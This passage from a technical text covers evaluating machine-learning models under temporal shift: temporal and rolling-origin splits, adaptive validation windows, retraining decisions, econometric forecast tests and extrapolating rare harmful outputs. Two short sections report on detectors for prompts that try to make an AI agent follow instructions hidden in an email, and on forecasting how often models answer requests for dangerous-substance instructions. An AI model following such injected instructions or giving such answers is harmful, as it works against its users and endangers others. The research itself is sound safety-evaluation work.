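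Overlapping inputs also require a gap between the training and test data. If one recording crosses the cut-off, the team should drop every window that contains readings from both sides. The gap should include any delay before deployment. If a model will spend three months in regulatory review before use, the team should test it on data that begin three months after its training data end.

A feature that looks back over the previous 90 days doesn't by itself require a 90-day gap between the training and test data, because the deployed model will also use the previous 90 days, including days from its own training period.

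### Measured differences between splits

Platte and colleagues compared three ways of splitting the same data by training 112 configurations under each, varying settings such as input features, window length and network size. The data came from two people walking through a mine with three phones, and the networks had to distinguish 95 classes, each a combination of place and walking direction. Performance was measured by macro precision, which is the share of predictions of each class that are correct, averaged over all classes. The median across configurations was 0.992 under the random split, 0.797 on a phone left out of training and 0.532 on a person left out. The held-out person's data also came from a held-out phone, so the last figure reflects both changes.

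The median drop within a configuration was 0.143 for a new phone and 0.413 for a new person. The random runs used a different learning-rate schedule from the others, but in a check in a second mine, that difference had an effect of about 0.007.

The random split was also a poor guide to which configuration to deploy. Its ranking of the configurations had a correlation of only 0.33 with the ranking on a new phone and 0.30 with the ranking on a new person, while those two rankings had a correlation of 0.89 with each other. Both weak correlations fell to about zero without the 16 configurations that received only the total strength of the field and failed under every split. Among the 83 configurations that scored above 0.95 under the random split, the correlations were −0.56 and −0.65.

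One reason is that the random split made the wrong features look useful. In the second mine, adding the phone's tilt to one set of inputs raised median precision by 0.010 under the random split but lowered it by 0.202 when tested on a new phone.

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SEROA*, retested three older classifiers that identify the type of service behind encrypted internet connections. Their data covered about eleven months and 89 types of application, which they grouped into five categories of service. With a random 70/30 split, all three classifiers had a macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over categories) above 90%. When the researchers trained on traffic from before 6 May 2021 and tested on traffic from that date onwards, macro-F1 fell to roughly 75%. It fell to 20–50% when they also froze the pretrained part of each network and trained only the final layer. The inputs in every category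 differed more between training and test data under the temporal split than under the random one, so training set size probably doesn't fully explain the drop. But the researchers used only one cut-off date, and another could have produced a larger or smaller drop.

A random split can give a higher score than a temporal one even when the data cover only two weeks. *Aeolus* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models that predict flight delays on 287,845 flights from the first half of June 2024. The average AUC was 0.639 with a random split and 0.582 with a temporal one. Guessing would score 0.5, so the models' advantage over guessing was about 40% smaller under the temporal split. Accuracy hardly changed, from 75.1% to 73.3%, and three of the seven models were more accurate under the temporal split. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference in AUC to leakage, but the last few days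 could also have been harder to predict, since such a short test period contains few weather systems. Comparing two splits cannot separate these explanations. Under either one, the AUC from the random split would have been a poor forecast of the models' AUC on those days.

For language models, new sources of data can matter as much as new dates. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, studied classifiers that use a language model's internal activations to detect malicious prompts, such as attempts to make an AI agent follow instructions hidden in an email. Fomin pooled 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts and compared ordinary cross-validation with a test that leaves out one whole dataset at a time. For classifiers built on Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, the AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 on held-out datasets. Across four language models, including two from the newer Qwen 3.5 family,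 the difference ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

Many of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a classifier can do well by recognising where a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified the source dataset 96.6% of the time. But a 12.5-point accuracy gap remained when Fomin looked only at five datasets that mix both kinds of prompt. The official test sets that came with six of the datasets, where the AUC was 0.997, did not reveal this problem because they came from the same sources as the training data.

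### Rolling-origin evaluation

A single temporal split tests the model on one stretch of the future, which amounts to one cluster in the sense of the last section. Rolling-origin evaluation repeats the exercise from several dates:

1. Pick a date, called the origin, and collect only the inputs and labels that were available then.
2. Make every choice on those data, including features, preprocessing, model settings and thresholds.
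3. Freeze the model, skip any delay before deployment, and score it over the period for which it would have been in use.
4. Move the origin forward by the interval at which the team plans to retrain, and repeat.

With 24 months of data, a first origin after month 12 and monthly retraining, this produces 12 scores. The training data can grow at every step or keep a fixed length by dropping the oldest month. The team should choose the option it will use in deployment, because the scores measure the whole routine of training and retraining rather than any single model. Their average estimates the routine's average risk over those 12 months, provided there was no data leakage. The team can use the spread of the scores in the prediction interval from the last section, but the scores are not fully independent because successive models share most of their training data.

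In *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) found that a detector's macro-F1 fell from 0.96 in shuffled cross-validation to 0.88 ± 0.06 under rolling-origin evaluation. The dataset had 1,529 half-second windows and only one recording of each type of attack, lasting a few minutes, so no split of it can show how well the detector would recognise the same attack on another day.

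A fuller version scores each model on every later period. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) does this for school portraits, product reviews and scientific abstracts covering between one decade and a century. It arranges the results in a matrix with a row for each training cut-off and a column for each test period. Each row shows how one model performs as it gets older. But later periods may be harder, so a column measures ageing better because it compares older and newer models on the same test cases. The newer models also had more training data, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of age. In these tests, the models with the highest accuracy on their own training period generally deteriorated fastest.

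### Which data should guide training choices

In step 2, the team needs validation data to choose settings or decide when to stop training. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, found that using the most recent data before the cut-off for this purpose often produces worse models, even though it makes validation resemble the final test.

The study tested eleven types of model on TabReD, a benchmark of industrial tabular datasets. The test data always came from after the training cut-off, and only the split of the earlier data into training and validation sets varied. Choosing the validation set at random, rather than using the most recent data, improved performance on the later test data by an average of 2.17%.

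Cai and Ye give two explanations. First, setting aside the latest data for validation forces the model to learn from older data. In an experiment with three models, moving the training data up to the cut-off while keeping the validation and test sets fixed improved performance by 1.62%. Second, if the validation data are closer to the training data than the test data are, validation gives a misleading picture of how well the model will cope with change. Reducing this mismatch improved performance by 0.59%.

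Cai and Ye measured the benefit of random validation with a temporal test, so their finding is about the validation split and does not support reporting a score from a random test split. A random validation score can help choose a good model even if it greatly overestimates that model's future performance.

Random validation also made results less stable, raising their standard deviation by an average of 154%. Cai and Ye propose training on the most recent data and validating on older data that is about as far in time from the training set as the test data is. This improved performance by 2.18% and raised the standard deviation by only 17%. The method assumes that data changes by similar amounts over similar intervals, whether forward or backward in time, which was roughly true of most of their datasets.

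Platte and colleagues' results show that random validation is dangerous when the split is full of near-copies and deployment means a new phone or person. In their case, it gave a useless ranking of configurations. A team that can run rolling-origin evaluation can try both kinds of validation at each origin, keep the one that leads to lower losses on later data, and set aside a final period for the reported score.

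### Predict, then score

Prequential evaluation applies the same principle to individual cases. The statistician Philip Dawid coined the name in 1984 from "predictive" and "sequential". For each case, the model predicts the outcome, the operator records the loss once the label arrives, and only then may the model learn from the case.

The average of the first n losses estimates the running risk, and it does so under remarkably weak assumptions. If losses lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average differs from the average of the expected losses, each taken given everything that happened before, by at most

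√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

This follows from the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality. With 10,000 cases and δ = 5%, the bound is 1.4 percentage points. The cases don't have to be independent or come from one distribution, and the model may change after every case, as long as it makes each prediction before using that case's label. The bound applies to a single check, made after a number of cases fixed in advance.

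The weakness is that the running risk can lag far behind the current risk, as it did in the thirty-week example. A common remedy is to give older losses less weight. With a fading factor α just below 1, the estimate is Sₙ/Nₙ, where

Sₙ = ℓₙ + α Sₙ₋₁ and Nₙ = 1 + α Nₙ₋₁

and both sums start at zero. For independent losses with equal variance, the effective sample size levels off at (1 + α)/(1 − α). At α = 0.99 it is 199, so an estimated error rate near 20% has a standard error of about 2.8 points however long the system runs. A larger α reduces the noise but responds more slowly to change. An operator who averages over the last k weeks faces the same trade-off in choosing k.

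### The adaptive rolling window

Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, let the data choose the window. They consider a fixed model and a batch of labelled cases from each period. Let μⱼ be the model's risk in period j, t the current period, μ̂ₖ the average loss over the last k periods and Nₖ the number of cases in them. The target is the current risk, μₜ. For any window chosen in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

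|μ̂ₖ − μₜ| ≤ φₖ + ψₖ

φₖ = max |μⱼ − μₜ| over the last k periods

ψₖ = σₖ √(2 ln(2/δ)/Nₖ) + 2M ln(2/δ)/(3Nₖ)

φₖ bounds the bias from old data, and ψₖ bounds the noise from limited data. σₖ² is the average variance of the losses in the window, and M is the width of the range of possible losses, which is 1 when the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. A longer window can only raise φₖ, but it usually lowers ψₖ.

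Suppose the operator in the thirty-week example gets 50 labels a week. The risk was 14% for ten weeks, then 20%, then 27.5%. At the end of week 30, with δ = 5%, the bound for four possible windows is as follows, in percentage points:

| Window | Cases | Bias term | Noise term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 50 | 0 | 22.1 | 22.1 |
| 10 weeks | 500 | 0 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 20 weeks | 1,000 | 7.5 | 3.9 | 11.4 |
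| 30 weeks | 1,500 | 13.5 | 3.0 | 16.5 |

Ten weeks is best, but the operator cannot compute this table without knowing the true risks. Han and colleagues replace both terms with quantities that the data do provide. For the noise term, they use the sample standard deviation v̂ₖ and a larger correction:

ψ̂ₖ = v̂ₖ √(2 ln(2/δ′)/Nₖ) + 8M ln(2/δ′)/(3(Nₖ − 1))

For the bias term, they compare the window with every shorter one:

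φ̂ₖ = max over i ≤ k of ( |μ̂ₖ − μ̂ᵢ| − ψ̂ₖ − ψ̂ᵢ )₊

The subscript + means that negative values count as zero. If the averages over a long window and a short one differ by more than noise can explain, the older data must have come from periods with a different risk. The method computes φ̂ₖ + ψ̂ₖ for every k, picks the window with the smallest sum, and reports the average loss over that window.

The guarantee is an oracle inequality, which compares the method with a hypothetical method that uses the true risks. If δ′ = δ/(3t), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most a constant times the smallest value of φₖ + ψₖ over all windows, up to factors that grow logarithmically with t and 1/δ.

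The proof compares the chosen window with any rival window. When all the noise bounds hold, φ̂ₖ is at most twice φₖ. If the chosen window is shorter than the rival, its bias is no larger, and the selection rule limits its noise. If the chosen window is longer, the two averages must be close, because a large difference would have raised φ̂ for the longer window and that window would not have been chosen. Either way, the error is at most three times the rival's value of φₖ + ψ̂ₖ.

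The theorem assumes that the batches are independent, that cases within a batch are independent draws from one distribution, and that the loss is bounded. Han and colleagues note that the loss can instead have light tails if the bound includes another logarithmic factor. Serial dependence, as with the dirty camera lens, makes ψ̂ₖ too small. The model must also be fixed independently of the data in the window. If the window reaches back into the model's training period, the losses there will be too low. The guarantee covers the current risk, not the future risk.

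The rule's constants affect its estimates in practice. With 50 labels a week, the noise allowances in the thirty-week example are so wide that no difference between windows counts as evidence of bias. The rule then picks all thirty weeks and gives an estimate of about 20.5%, seven points below the current risk. Even with 1,000 labels a week, a calculation that ignores sampling noise in the averages gives a window of about 18 weeks and an estimate of about 24%. Both results are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees an error within a multiple of the best bound. Han and colleagues set M to 0 and δ′ to 0.1 in their experiments, which makes the rule more sensitive but gives up the formal guarantee. With these settings and 1,000 labels a week, the same calculation gives a window of 13 weeks and an estimate of about 26%.

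### How fast change shortens the window

The trade-off has a simple solution when the risk changes by at most Δ from one period to the next. With one case per period, the bias over k periods is at most (k − 1)Δ and the noise is of order 1/√k. Ignoring constants, the best window minimises

kΔ + 1/√k

Setting the derivative to zero gives Δ = ½k^(−3/2), so the best k is of order Δ^(−2/3) and the error is of order Δ^(1/3). If the risk changes eight times as fast, the window should be a quarter as long, and the error doubles. The adaptive method achieves the same order of error without knowing Δ, apart from logarithmic factors.

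With B cases per period and a loss whose standard deviation is σ, minimising kΔ + σ/√(Bk) gives a rule of thumb:

k ≈ (σ / (2Δ√B))^(2/3)

A model with a 10% error rate has σ = 0.3. With 50 labels a week and a risk that moves by up to 0.5 percentage points a week, the best window is between two and three weeks. If the risk moves by at most 0.05 percentage points a week, the best window is about twelve weeks. The rule is only a starting point because it balances the worst-case bias against one standard error, but an operator can use it to check a window chosen by habit.

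### Results on preprints and house prices

Han and colleagues tested how well the method chooses between models, but not how well it estimates one model's risk. To compare two models, they apply the same window rule to the difference between the models' losses on each case. This can justify a longer window than either model's own risk would, because a change that makes both models worse by the same amount leaves the difference unchanged. With more than two candidates, they run a knockout tournament.

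One experiment used 118,883 machine learning papers posted on the preprint server arXiv over 200 weeks up to the end of 2023. The candidates estimated the share of papers about deep learning, and the selection rule had only five validation papers a week. The other experiment used 211,432 apartment sales in Dubai over 192 months and ten candidate price models. For the papers, the table shows the mean excess risk, which measures squared error against the true share. For the apartments, it shows the mean squared error of the log price. Lower is better for both.

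| Validation window | Papers (excess risk × 1,000) | Apartments (squared error) |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 1 period | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| 4 periods | 4.5 | 0.069 |
| 16 periods | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 64 periods | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| 256 periods | 1.9 | 0.095 |

On each dataset, a different fixed window did better than the adaptive one. For the papers, where the share changed slowly, a 64-week window had about 30% lower excess risk. For the apartments, where prices moved abruptly, a four-month window was slightly better. But a 64-period window, chosen because it worked for the papers, would have had 28% higher error than the adaptive method on the apartments. A fixed window of 16 periods matched the adaptive method on both datasets, so these results are modest evidence for adapting. The method is most useful to a team that has no earlier data to choose a window with. A team with a few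 years of labelled history can run the adaptive rule and several fixed windows through a rolling-origin evaluation and see which would have worked best.

All of these windows are continuous and end at the present. Han and colleagues point out that their method doesn't use trends or seasonal patterns, so it can't skip the months in between and use last December's data to estimate the risk this December.

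## Forecasting a model's future error

Labelled cases from a recent window measure the current risk, but forecasting next month's risk also requires an assumption about how future risk relates to past risk. The data in the thirty-week example are consistent with a week-40 risk of 17% and with one of 35%. Any method that uses only those data gives the same forecast whichever is true. A forecast of 26% is nine points off in either case, and any other forecast is further off in one of them.

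An interval forecast has the same problem as a single number. Suppose a method produces an interval that contains the future risk at least 95% of the time in every possible world. The past data have the same distribution in both worlds, so the interval must contain 17% at least 95% of the time and 35% at least 95% of the time. At least 90% of the time, it must therefore contain both values and be at least 18 points wide. If the operator can't rule out future error rates of 0% and 100%, the interval must usually run from 0 to 100%. Collecting more data from the first thirty weeks would not narrow the interval, because those data also have the same distribution in both worlds.

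### Assumptions about how the risk will change

The simplest assumption, stability, is that future risk equals current risk. The forecast is then the current estimate, and its only error is sampling error. A looser assumption lets the risk vary from month to month around a fixed average, as in the prediction interval built from monthly scores.

An operator could instead assume that the risk moves by at most Δ per period. After h periods it can have moved by at most hΔ, so a forecast that averages the last k periods satisfies

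|μ̂ₖ − μₜ₊ₕ| ≤ (k − 1)Δ + ψₖ + hΔ

where μ̂ₖ is the average loss over those periods, μₜ₊ₕ is the future risk and ψₖ is the bound on sampling noise. With Δ at 0.5 points a week, forecasting ten weeks ahead adds 5 points to the error bound. The extra term doesn't depend on k, so the best window for this bound is the same at every horizon. If the weekly changes were independent, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 points, their ten-week total would have a standard deviation of only 1.6 points, because rises and falls partly cancel. The bound is wider because it also covers changes that all go in one direction.

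Past data can show that a proposed Δ is too small but not that it is large enough. In the example, the largest weekly change had been 6 points by week 20, but the risk rose by 7.5 points in week 21. An operator who then set Δ at 7.5 would have to add 75 points to a ten-week forecast, which would make the bound useless. The assumption suits slow drift much better than sudden change.

If conditions recur, the operator can forecast next December's error from last December's, assuming the next cycle resembles earlier ones. Two years of data contain only two Decembers to check this assumption.

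If the error follows a trend, the operator can fit a straight line to k past scores and extend it. With normally distributed, independent deviations from the line, the standard error of the forecast for the score h periods ahead is

s √( 1 + 1/k + 12(h + (k − 1)/2)² / (k(k² − 1)) )

where s is the standard deviation of the scores around the line. With twelve monthly scores and s at 1 point, the 95% range is ±2.6 points for next month and ±4.0 points for a year ahead. Those ranges assume that the line stays straight. Six months of rising error fit a steady decline in quality and also the first half of a yearly cycle, and the two explanations give opposite forecasts for the next six months.

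### Forecasting degradation to decide when to retrain

A degradation forecaster learns from a team's own records how error changes as models age. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) uses one to weigh the cost of training a new model against the cost of the old model's mistakes. In the paper's setting, labelled datasets arrive one after another, and each time the operator either trains a new model or keeps the current one.

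Let pe(i, j) be the expected loss when a model trained in period i is tested on data from period j. These values form a matrix of training and test periods like the one Holzinger and Colletti used. The operator knows some of the past entries, but the decision depends on future ones, including those for models that nobody has trained yet.

The forecaster, called UPF, is a linear regression with four inputs: the training period i, the test period j, the model's age j − i, and a measure of recent shift. The shift measure compares the average value of each feature in the two latest datasets and adds up the absolute differences. In the main experiments, the regression started with only 21 known entries.

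The regression predicts a mean error μ, and the scatter around the fitted line gives a standard deviation σ. Regol and colleagues convert these into a Beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1, with parameters μν and (1 − μ)ν, where

ν = μ(1 − μ)/σ² − 1

With a predicted error of 20% and a σ of 4 points, the 95% range is about 13% to 28%.

Retraining enters through the total cost over T future periods:

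cost = α × (number of retrainings) + (sum of the error rates in the T periods)

Here α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. At α = 0.9, retraining is worthwhile only if the reductions in error rate across periods add up to more than 90 percentage points, for example about 11 points in each of eight periods. At α = 0.1, they need to add up to more than 10 points.

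At each step, UPF simulates the total cost of retraining now and of keeping the current model, including the effect of later decisions, and picks the option whose cost has the lower 95th percentile. An option with a more uncertain cost therefore needs a lower average cost to be chosen. Regol and colleagues tried comparing medians instead on six datasets, and the results were worse on five.

A simple calculation can sometimes rule out retraining without a forecaster. Suppose that moving the training date by one period changes the error on any later data by at most L. Retraining after t periods then saves at most tL in each of the remaining T − t + 1 periods. When T = 8, the total saving is at most 20L. If L is 1 point, that is 20 points, so retraining can't be worthwhile at α = 0.9 but might be at α = 0.1.

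UPF assumes that past errors help predict later ones. It also treats the errors in different periods as independent once the inputs are known. If the fitted trend is wrong, however, the forecasts will miss in the same direction in every period, and the simulations will understate the uncertainty in the total cost.

Regol and colleagues compared UPF with drift detectors, which trigger retraining when the data or the error rate changes, and with three versions of CARA, an earlier method that also takes retraining costs into account. The table shows the area under the curve of total cost against α for the five real datasets, where lower is better. For the detectors and CARA, it shows the result of the best variant on each dataset, chosen with hindsight. The oracle is given every future error rate.

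| Dataset | Best drift detector | Best CARA | UPF | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 2.810 | 2.715 | 2.578 | 2.422 |
| Flight delays | 2.635 | 2.275 | 2.287 | 2.230 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.1298 | 0.1294 | 0.1293 | 0.1275 |
| Game reviews | 0.3217 | 0.3202 | 0.3189 | 0.3170 |
| Wildlife photographs | 3.737 | 3.753 | 3.050 | 2.497 |

UPF also had the lowest cost on two synthetic datasets, bringing its total to six of seven. CARA did slightly better on the other dataset, flight delays. UPF's gain was large on wildlife photographs, moderate on electricity prices and negligible on Yelp reviews. Even on electricity prices, UPF often did not retrain when retraining would have been worthwhile. At α = 0.1 it retrained 2.5 times on average and reached 75% accuracy, while the oracle retrained 5.6 times and reached 83%.

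### Whether error rises steadily

A forecaster of this kind works best if models age in a regular way. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, using four standard model types on 32 datasets from weather, hospital operations, air travel and finance. For each of the 128 model-dataset pairs, they simulated 20,000 deployments, training on one year of data from a random date and testing after a random delay. They report degradation in 91% of the pairs but give no threshold for how large or lasting a rise in error had to be to count as degradation.

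The 91% also covers very different patterns. Some errors rose gradually, some stayed low for a year and then shot up, and some followed a yearly cycle. In some cases the typical error hardly changed, but the gap between good and bad outcomes widened. On one dataset, a neural network deteriorated sharply after a year while a linear model remained accurate, so the data alone did not determine the pattern. The decline was more regular in *Dyport*, a 2024 benchmark for systems that generate biomedical hypotheses, where models trained on data up to 2015 got gradually worse on each later year to 2022.

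More recent evidence is also mixed. Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues (2025), in *Prepared for the Unknown*, studied models that predict processor and memory use on eight machines at the bank ING. Without retraining, error stayed roughly constant on most of the 16 series but drifted upwards for memory use on five machines. For processor use on one machine, it rose steeply in the first weeks and then fell without any change to the model, so a trend fitted during the rise would have wrongly forecast further increases.

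The study also compared monthly retraining with retraining only after a drift detector raised an alarm. Waiting for alarms cut the number of retrainings by 50% to 67%. With alarm-based retraining, forecast error was lower on seven series, unchanged on one and higher on eight. Most differences were small, but on one machine's memory use the error was 19% higher. That machine had short, sudden changes, and the detector goes inactive after each alarm while it collects new reference data.

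Kwak, Jung and Park (2027), in *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting*, tested UPF on eight standard time-series datasets with three types of forecasting model. On average, retraining at fixed intervals ranked above UPF with all three types, and never retraining ranked above it with one. 44% of UPF's retrainings came when the error of a never-retrained model was about to rise, compared with 48% for the fixed schedule.

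This test is not quite fair to UPF, because Kwak and colleagues had to adapt it from error rates to squared errors and ranked methods by forecast error alone, whereas UPF is also designed to reduce retraining. But the result suggests that UPF's success in forecasting degradation doesn't automatically carry over to other kinds of model.

The paper's own method, PILOT, uses recent errors to predict only whether the average error over the next 48 hours will exceed that of the last 48. About 71% of its retrainings came before a rise in average error. PILOT had the best average rank with all three model types, although its advantage over the fixed schedule was not statistically significant for one of them.

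Kwak and colleagues also tested a matched schedule, with as many retrainings as PILOT but spaced evenly over the test period. It did worse than no retraining on four of the eight datasets, which they take as evidence that timing matters. However, on one of those four datasets, the regular fixed schedule had almost the same number of evenly spaced retrainings and a squared error of 0.451, compared with 0.562 for the matched schedule. The result may therefore depend heavily on the exact retraining dates or other details of the set-up.

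### Tests from econometrics

Economists have developed tests of whether one forecasting method is more accurate than another and whether a method has stopped working. Operators can apply these tests to forecasts of a model's error.

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard comparison in 1995. Let dₜ be the loss of the first forecast for period t minus the loss of the second, where the loss might be the absolute difference between forecast and measured error. The null hypothesis is that E[dₜ] = 0. With P periods, the statistic is

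DM = d̄ / √(σ̂²_LR / P)

where d̄ is the average difference and σ̂²_LR its long-run variance, which allows for dependence between periods. Under the null hypothesis, DM approximately follows a standard normal distribution. If the first method's error is 0.3 points larger on average over 100 weeks, and the long-run standard deviation is 1.5 points, DM is 0.3/0.15 = 2, which is just significant at the 5% level.

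The test assumes that the mean and covariances of dₜ stay constant and that values further apart in time depend less on each other. If the first method is two points better for 50 weeks and two points worse for the next 50, the average d̄ is zero and the test finds no difference.

An average over the past may also be a poor basis for choosing a forecast now. In a 2003 working paper, Giacomini and White argued that the existing tests do not necessarily identify which method will do better in future. Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, propose a stricter null hypothesis:

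E[dₜ₊₁ | information available at t] = 0

If this holds, nothing known today helps to predict which forecast will do better next period. The analyst picks a few indicators hₜ, such as a constant and the latest difference dₜ, and multiplies each by the next difference to get Zₜ₊₁ = hₜdₜ₊₁. For forecasts one period ahead, the statistic is

GW = n Z̄′ Ω̂⁻¹ Z̄

where n is the number of products, Z̄ is their average and Ω̂ is the average of ZZ′. Under the null hypothesis, GW approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are indicators. Longer horizons require a long-run version of Ω̂.

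The data do not have to follow one fixed distribution, but the dependence between observations must fade as they get further apart in time. The models must also be fitted on a limited window of history, so that estimation error never disappears. The test therefore compares whole forecasting procedures, including the window and the fitting method, and it allows both models to be wrong. Giacomini and White also give a rule that uses current information to choose the better forecast for a future date. The analyst can regress dₜ₊₁ on hₜ and choose the method with the lower predicted loss. This choice is useful only if the relationship between the indicators and the losses persists.

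*Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* objects that this null hypothesis cannot hold when the methods use a rolling window, and that it often fails even without parameter estimation. Squared error shows why it is so demanding. If the two forecasts are f₁ and f₂ and the outcome is y, then

d = (y − f₁)² − (y − f₂)² = (f₁ − f₂)(f₁ + f₂ − 2y)

When two forecasts differ, the expected value of their loss difference, d, is zero only if the expected outcome lies exactly halfway between them. There is rarely any reason for this to hold in every period, so the test is safer as a check on whether particular indicators predict d than as a test of whether two methods are equally good.

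Comparing two methods doesn't show whether either still works. Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, define a breakdown as performance on new data that is significantly worse than performance on the data used for fitting. The null hypothesis is that the expected loss is the same on both. For a model fitted once on m cases and then used on n more, the statistic is

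t = (L̄_new − L̄_old) / ( σ̂_LR √(1/m + 1/n) )

where L̄_new and L̄_old are the average losses. The null distribution is approximately standard normal if the variance of the losses also stays constant and dependence fades. Machine learning models often have very low loss on their training data, so an operator should use held-out reference data for L̄_old.

Perron and Yamamoto (2018) show that, for a model fitted once, this is a test for a single change in the average loss at a known date, the start of the new data. The test loses power if the change comes later. Suppose the operator in the thirty-week example has 2,000 reference cases and 50 labels a week, all independent. After 15 weeks, the average error in deployment is 16%, compared with 14% on the reference data, and t is about 1.3. The one-sided 5% threshold is 1.64, so the test misses the increase, although the current risk has been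 20% for five weeks. *A New Approach for Detecting Shifts in Forecast Accuracy* (Chiu, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) attributes the low power of common tests in small samples to their emphasis on avoiding false alarms. It chooses the false-alarm rate by weighing it against the consequences of missing a breakdown.

Giacomini and Rossi also use the framework to predict breakdowns, by regressing the excess loss on information available when the forecast was made. This again assumes that the relationship will last. *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns* (2009), the published version, finds a breakdown in forecasts of US inflation based on the Phillips curve, which relates inflation to unemployment. It links the breakdown to inflation volatility and changes in monetary policy.

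Their fluctuation test, published in 2010, handles the case where two methods take turns being better. It computes the Diebold–Mariano comparison over a rolling window of w periods:

Fₜ = (1 / (σ̂_LR √w)) × (sum of d over the w periods around t)

The null hypothesis is that the expected difference is zero in every period, and the test rejects it if the largest absolute value of Fₜ exceeds a threshold. Because the analyst looks at many windows, the threshold at the 5% level is higher than the usual 1.96. It is about 3.0 when each window covers 30% of the periods. The test assumes the long-run variance is constant. It can find the reversal that cancelled out in the 100-week example, but it doesn't show whether the latest winner will stay ahead.

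### Extrapolating to many more queries

A forecast can also cover a larger volume of use rather than a later date. If a language model produces no harmful answers in 1,000 independent test queries, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.3%. At that rate, a million queries would produce about 3,000 failures.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each query by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer shows the behaviour. A query that has never produced a harmful answer may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million. The researchers estimate this probability by sampling many answers or, for one specific harmful answer, by computing the probability that the model assigns to that answer.

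They turn each elicitation probability p into a score ψ = −ln(−ln p). Extreme-value theory describes how the largest values in big samples behave. For a broad class of distributions, it implies that the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is close to a straight line when ψ is large:

ln P(score > ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. To forecast the level that only one query in n exceeds, they set the left side to ln(1/n) and solve for ψ. Each time n grows tenfold, −ln p shrinks by a constant factor. Suppose the one-in-100 query has p = 10⁻⁶ and the one-in-1,000 query has p = 10⁻⁴, so that −ln p falls by a third. The fit then predicts that p will be about 0.2% for the one-in-10,000 query, 1.7% for one in 100,000 and 6.5% for one in a million.

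From these values they also calculate the chance of at least one harmful answer when each query gets a single answer:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This can be high even if no single query is dangerous. With 10,000 queries at p = 10⁻⁴ each, it is 63%.

The main tests used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The queries asked four Claude models from 2024 for instructions on making dangerous substances. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a baseline that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries. If the 72% and 1.7 figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, and the baseline 72%.

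The forecasts were more accurate in a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude. The test counted any answer that contained a key term for the substance.

All of these results depend on evaluation and deployment queries coming from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues drew both from the same pool of generated queries, so they tested the effect of volume alone. They note that real attackers may adapt to the model and that users may find new applications for it. Extreme values are especially sensitive to such changes. Suppose one deployment query in 10,000 is of a type missing from the evaluation, and each query of that type has a 50% chance of eliciting a harmful answer. A million deployment queries would then produce about 50 harmful answers from this type, however well the line fitted the original scores. The fit also assumes that the ten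 highest scores already show the shape of the tail. The largest extrapolation Jones and colleagues could check was about a thousandfold.

### Checking a forecaster against "no change"

An operator can test any forecaster of a model's error on its past forecasts. At each origin of a rolling-origin evaluation, it forecasts the error h periods ahead using only the labels available then. Once the later labels arrive, the operator compares its misses with those of a "no change" forecast, which simply repeats the current estimate:

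skill = 1 − (average absolute miss of the forecaster) / (average absolute miss of "no change")

A skill of zero means the forecaster is no more accurate than the baseline. The Diebold–Mariano test can help show whether a positive skill could be due to chance. If a model's error varies strongly by season, its error in the same season last year is a useful second baseline.

The "no change" baseline needs to be a good estimate of the current risk. With 50 labels a week and a 14% error rate, one week's score has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points, so a forecaster could beat last week's raw score just by averaging over more weeks, without predicting any change. The average over a well-chosen window is a fairer baseline.

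The baseline must also predict as far ahead as the model does. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues divide their models' average error by that of a forecast that repeats the previous value. But their data are hourly, so the baseline predicts one hour ahead while the models predict up to two weeks ahead, which is much harder. Regol and colleagues compared UPF's error forecasts with those of two deliberately weakened versions. The comparison shows that better forecasts lead to cheaper decisions, but beating the weakened versions is an easier test than beating a forecast of no change.

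It may take a long record to show that a forecaster is useful. Suppose it reduces the average miss by 0.2 points compared with another method, and the difference between the two methods' misses has a standard deviation of 1 point. Detecting the improvement 80% of the time at the 5% significance level takes about 196 independent periods, which is almost four years of weekly forecasts or 16 years of monthly ones. Pooling the records of several models reduces the number of periods needed only if the models' errors do not all rise and fall together.

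## Reweighting old test data to match new conditions

The forecasts in the last section relied on recent labels. Without them, an operator can sometimes still estimate the current risk from the old reference data and the new inputs. The operator gives some old cases more weight than others so that the weighted reference data match the new conditions. The right weights depend on the type of shift.

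### Importance weighting

Write p(x) for the probability of input x in the reference data, q(x) for its probability now, and r(x) for the model's expected loss on cases with input x. Covariate shift leaves P(Y|X) unchanged, so for a fixed model r(x) is the same before and after. The current risk is therefore

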